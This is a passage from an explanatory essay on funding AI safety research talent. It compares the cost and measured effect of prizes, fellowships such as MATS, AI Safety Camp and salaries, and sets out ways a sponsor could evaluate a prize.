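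So the ranking shows how much depends on choosing the right topic, not that competitions are better than salaries. The Center also modelled a $50,000 competition on AI systems that avoid seeking power, a topic it considered 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. In the model, that competition would produce a research year for about $100. Dai might give metaphilosophy a similar weight, but someone who shares Leahy's doubts might give it a weight near zero, and no model can settle that disagreement.

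The yearly discount affects which participants look best. According to the Center for AI Safety, in the model, one research year today is worth as much as six done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay would need only 0.23 of a year then to match one today. The Center acknowledges that some people hold this view because they expect useful safety work to depend on more advanced models.

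AI progress is another reason to discount later work. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects AI systems to outdo top human experts by 2028, and would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Another reader replied that people now need less experience to contribute because AI models help them, and that little of their impact comes from research anyway.

### What follow-up has found

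Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed 17 training and fellowship programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

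MATS, one of the more open programmes, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In its survey of former fellows, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines two different answers, and fewer than half of the former fellows responded. Thomas-Walters is more worried that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field on their own.

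Other answers suggest that MATS often speeds up work that would have happened anyway. MATS reports that 10% of former fellows thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The formula should count only the time gained in these cases, so if a fellow starts a ten-year career six months early, the programme has added half a year.

A 2025 MATS survey had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A contest can provide some of these benefits, particularly a stronger CV, but most contests offer no mentor.

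Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to speed up careers and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He didn't want to choose fellows at random for a study, because he thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away and every group of fellows counts. This is a fair objection to random selection, but it doesn't apply to looking up what rejected applicants did later.

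The only outside assessment that Thomas-Walters found published in full is of AI Safety Camp, where Leong ran his project on wise AI. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Holton and Yagudin disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned the work and that Arb's directors are former participants. Even so, the estimate is modest, and they acknowledge that researchers who seem to have got their start at the camp may not have needed it.

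### Other uses of the same money

Rethink Priorities suggested that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be better than a giant prize. A salary buys close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of attention that produce nothing useful. Paying salaries also avoids the work of running a contest.

The following comparison shows roughly what $100,000 would buy. The hours are totals, before subtracting work that would have happened anyway.

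| Use of the money | Price | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Contest like ELK | $56 an hour | 1,800 hours |
| MATS fellowships in autumn 2026 | about $30,000 each | 1,300 hours |
| Stipends at OpenAI's 2023 level for graduate students | $75,000 a year | 2,700 hours |
| Salary and costs of a talented scientist | $500,000 a year | 400 hours |
| AI Safety Camp | $12,000–30,000 per new researcher | three to eight new researchers |

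The MATS figure covers the $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing that MATS offered for ten weeks, but not housing, meals, travel or staff. The camp's organisers took their figure from Arb's preliminary results.

An hour of ELK work cost slightly less than an hour of a MATS fellowship, but the fellow works full-time with an expert's help and has passed a difficult selection process. Those advantages could easily outweigh the difference in price. A stipend looks cheapest, but the sponsor has to find someone who can work without much supervision.

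Mentoring takes time that the MATS budget doesn't include, because the mentors volunteer. If a mentor spends two hours a week with a fellow for ten weeks, and an hour of the mentor's research is worth five of the fellow's, the mentor's 20 hours are worth 100 of the fellow's 400. Thomas-Walters cites a review suggesting that AI safety is short of senior mentors, while up to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. On a topic with eight researchers, the mentor may be the hardest person to find. A contest also needs experts, but an expert can judge an entry in an hour.

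Retreats take less of experts' time, and some people credit them with changing their careers. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving collected several such accounts for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Max Nadeau, for example, went to a small workshop expecting to stay in the area for three days and remained for six weeks. A conversation there led to a teaching job, then an internship at the research group Redwood. A participant in a different event was struck by how much the organisers had spent on each person, and took it as a "big, costly signal" that he in particular should think about AI risk. The spending seems to have encouraged him, although Bergal chose these accounts from people whose work she admires.

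Her team also asked 329 people in 2023 to name the four main influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%, and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. No prize appears among the 27 most common answers. This is weak evidence against prizes, because few existed before 2023 and Bergal's team found some respondents through the kinds of organisation it funds. But the results support the advice Dai received about publishing his own work regularly.

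### Where the new people come from

Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities argued that a giant prize would mostly move alignment researchers from one problem to another unless a large share of the entrants came from outside the field.

Moving a researcher from one safety topic to another can add value, but less than recruiting someone new to safety. Suppose a sponsor thinks an hour on metaphilosophy is worth three on another safety topic. Moving an hour from that topic to metaphilosophy then gains two thirds as much as adding an hour that would otherwise have contributed nothing to safety. If the two topics are equally valuable, the move gains nothing.

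The effect also depends on which topic the person leaves. If someone leaves interpretability, colleagues could probably do much of the work that person would have done. Agent foundations has only eight people, so losing one might end a line of research, yet their interests are the closest to Dai's. A metaphilosophy prize that recruited two of them would seem successful if judged only by the number of recruits, but it would shrink another neglected topic by a quarter. Recruiting from academic philosophy is safer, because the field is large and few philosophers work on AI safety.

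Fellowships offer some evidence of how often this happens. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, and allowed several answers. The most common was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, while 13% chose alignment research with a mentor. Only 21% chose working at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows who would have done alignment research anyway may have become more productive through MATS, but the programme did not bring them into the field.

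Displacement can also happen after a newcomer arrives. Thomas-Walters points out that placing someone in a job adds a researcher only if the employer wouldn't have hired somebody equally good. This is a serious problem for programmes that place people in large organisations, but less so for the most neglected topics, where there are hardly any jobs to compete for and a newcomer usually creates a new position.

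### What a sponsor could measure

A sponsor can start by asking every entrant, in a short survey, how many hours they spent, what they would otherwise have done with the time, and what they had worked on in the previous two years. The best time to ask is when they submit, before they know the result. The judges shouldn't see the answers, to avoid the incentive problem that Christiano pointed out.

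A second survey two years later would have a lower response rate. If 18 of 40 entrants reply and nine of them still work on the topic, the true share could be from 23% to 78%, depending on how many of the other 22 still do. The sponsor can narrow this range by searching for papers, posts and job titles under all 40 names. Comparing the results with each person's earlier publications also shows which topics people left.

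To measure the effect of its money, the sponsor needs a comparison group. Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants just above the acceptance cut-off with those just below it, since judges can't reliably tell them apart. She would check who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. MATS has plenty of data for this, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Smaller programmes would have to combine their results. The method works less well if most of a programme's value comes from its two or three best participants, because those people were never near the cut-off.

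For a prize, this comparison measures the effect of winning but not the effect of the contest itself, because the losers also saw the announcement and did the work. It would suit follow-up grants better. Suppose 20 entrants are about equally promising and the sponsor can fund only ten, chosen by lottery. Two years later, four of the funded group and one of the others still work on the topic. Even if the grants had no effect on who stayed, the lottery would put at least four of those five people in the funded group about 15% of the time. A small sponsor would therefore have to repeat the lottery for several years to learn much from it.

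To measure the contest's effect, the sponsor needs to compare its topic with others, as Jin and colleagues did in their study of prizewinning topics. Before announcing the prize, the sponsor could choose five similarly small topics that no funder is promoting and publish the list, so that nobody can change it later to make the prize look more effective. If the sponsor's topic gains three researchers in two years and the others gain an average of one each, the best estimate is that the prize added two. That estimate would be very uncertain, because one organisation's decision can halve a field this small, so the sponsor should also ask the three newcomers why they came.
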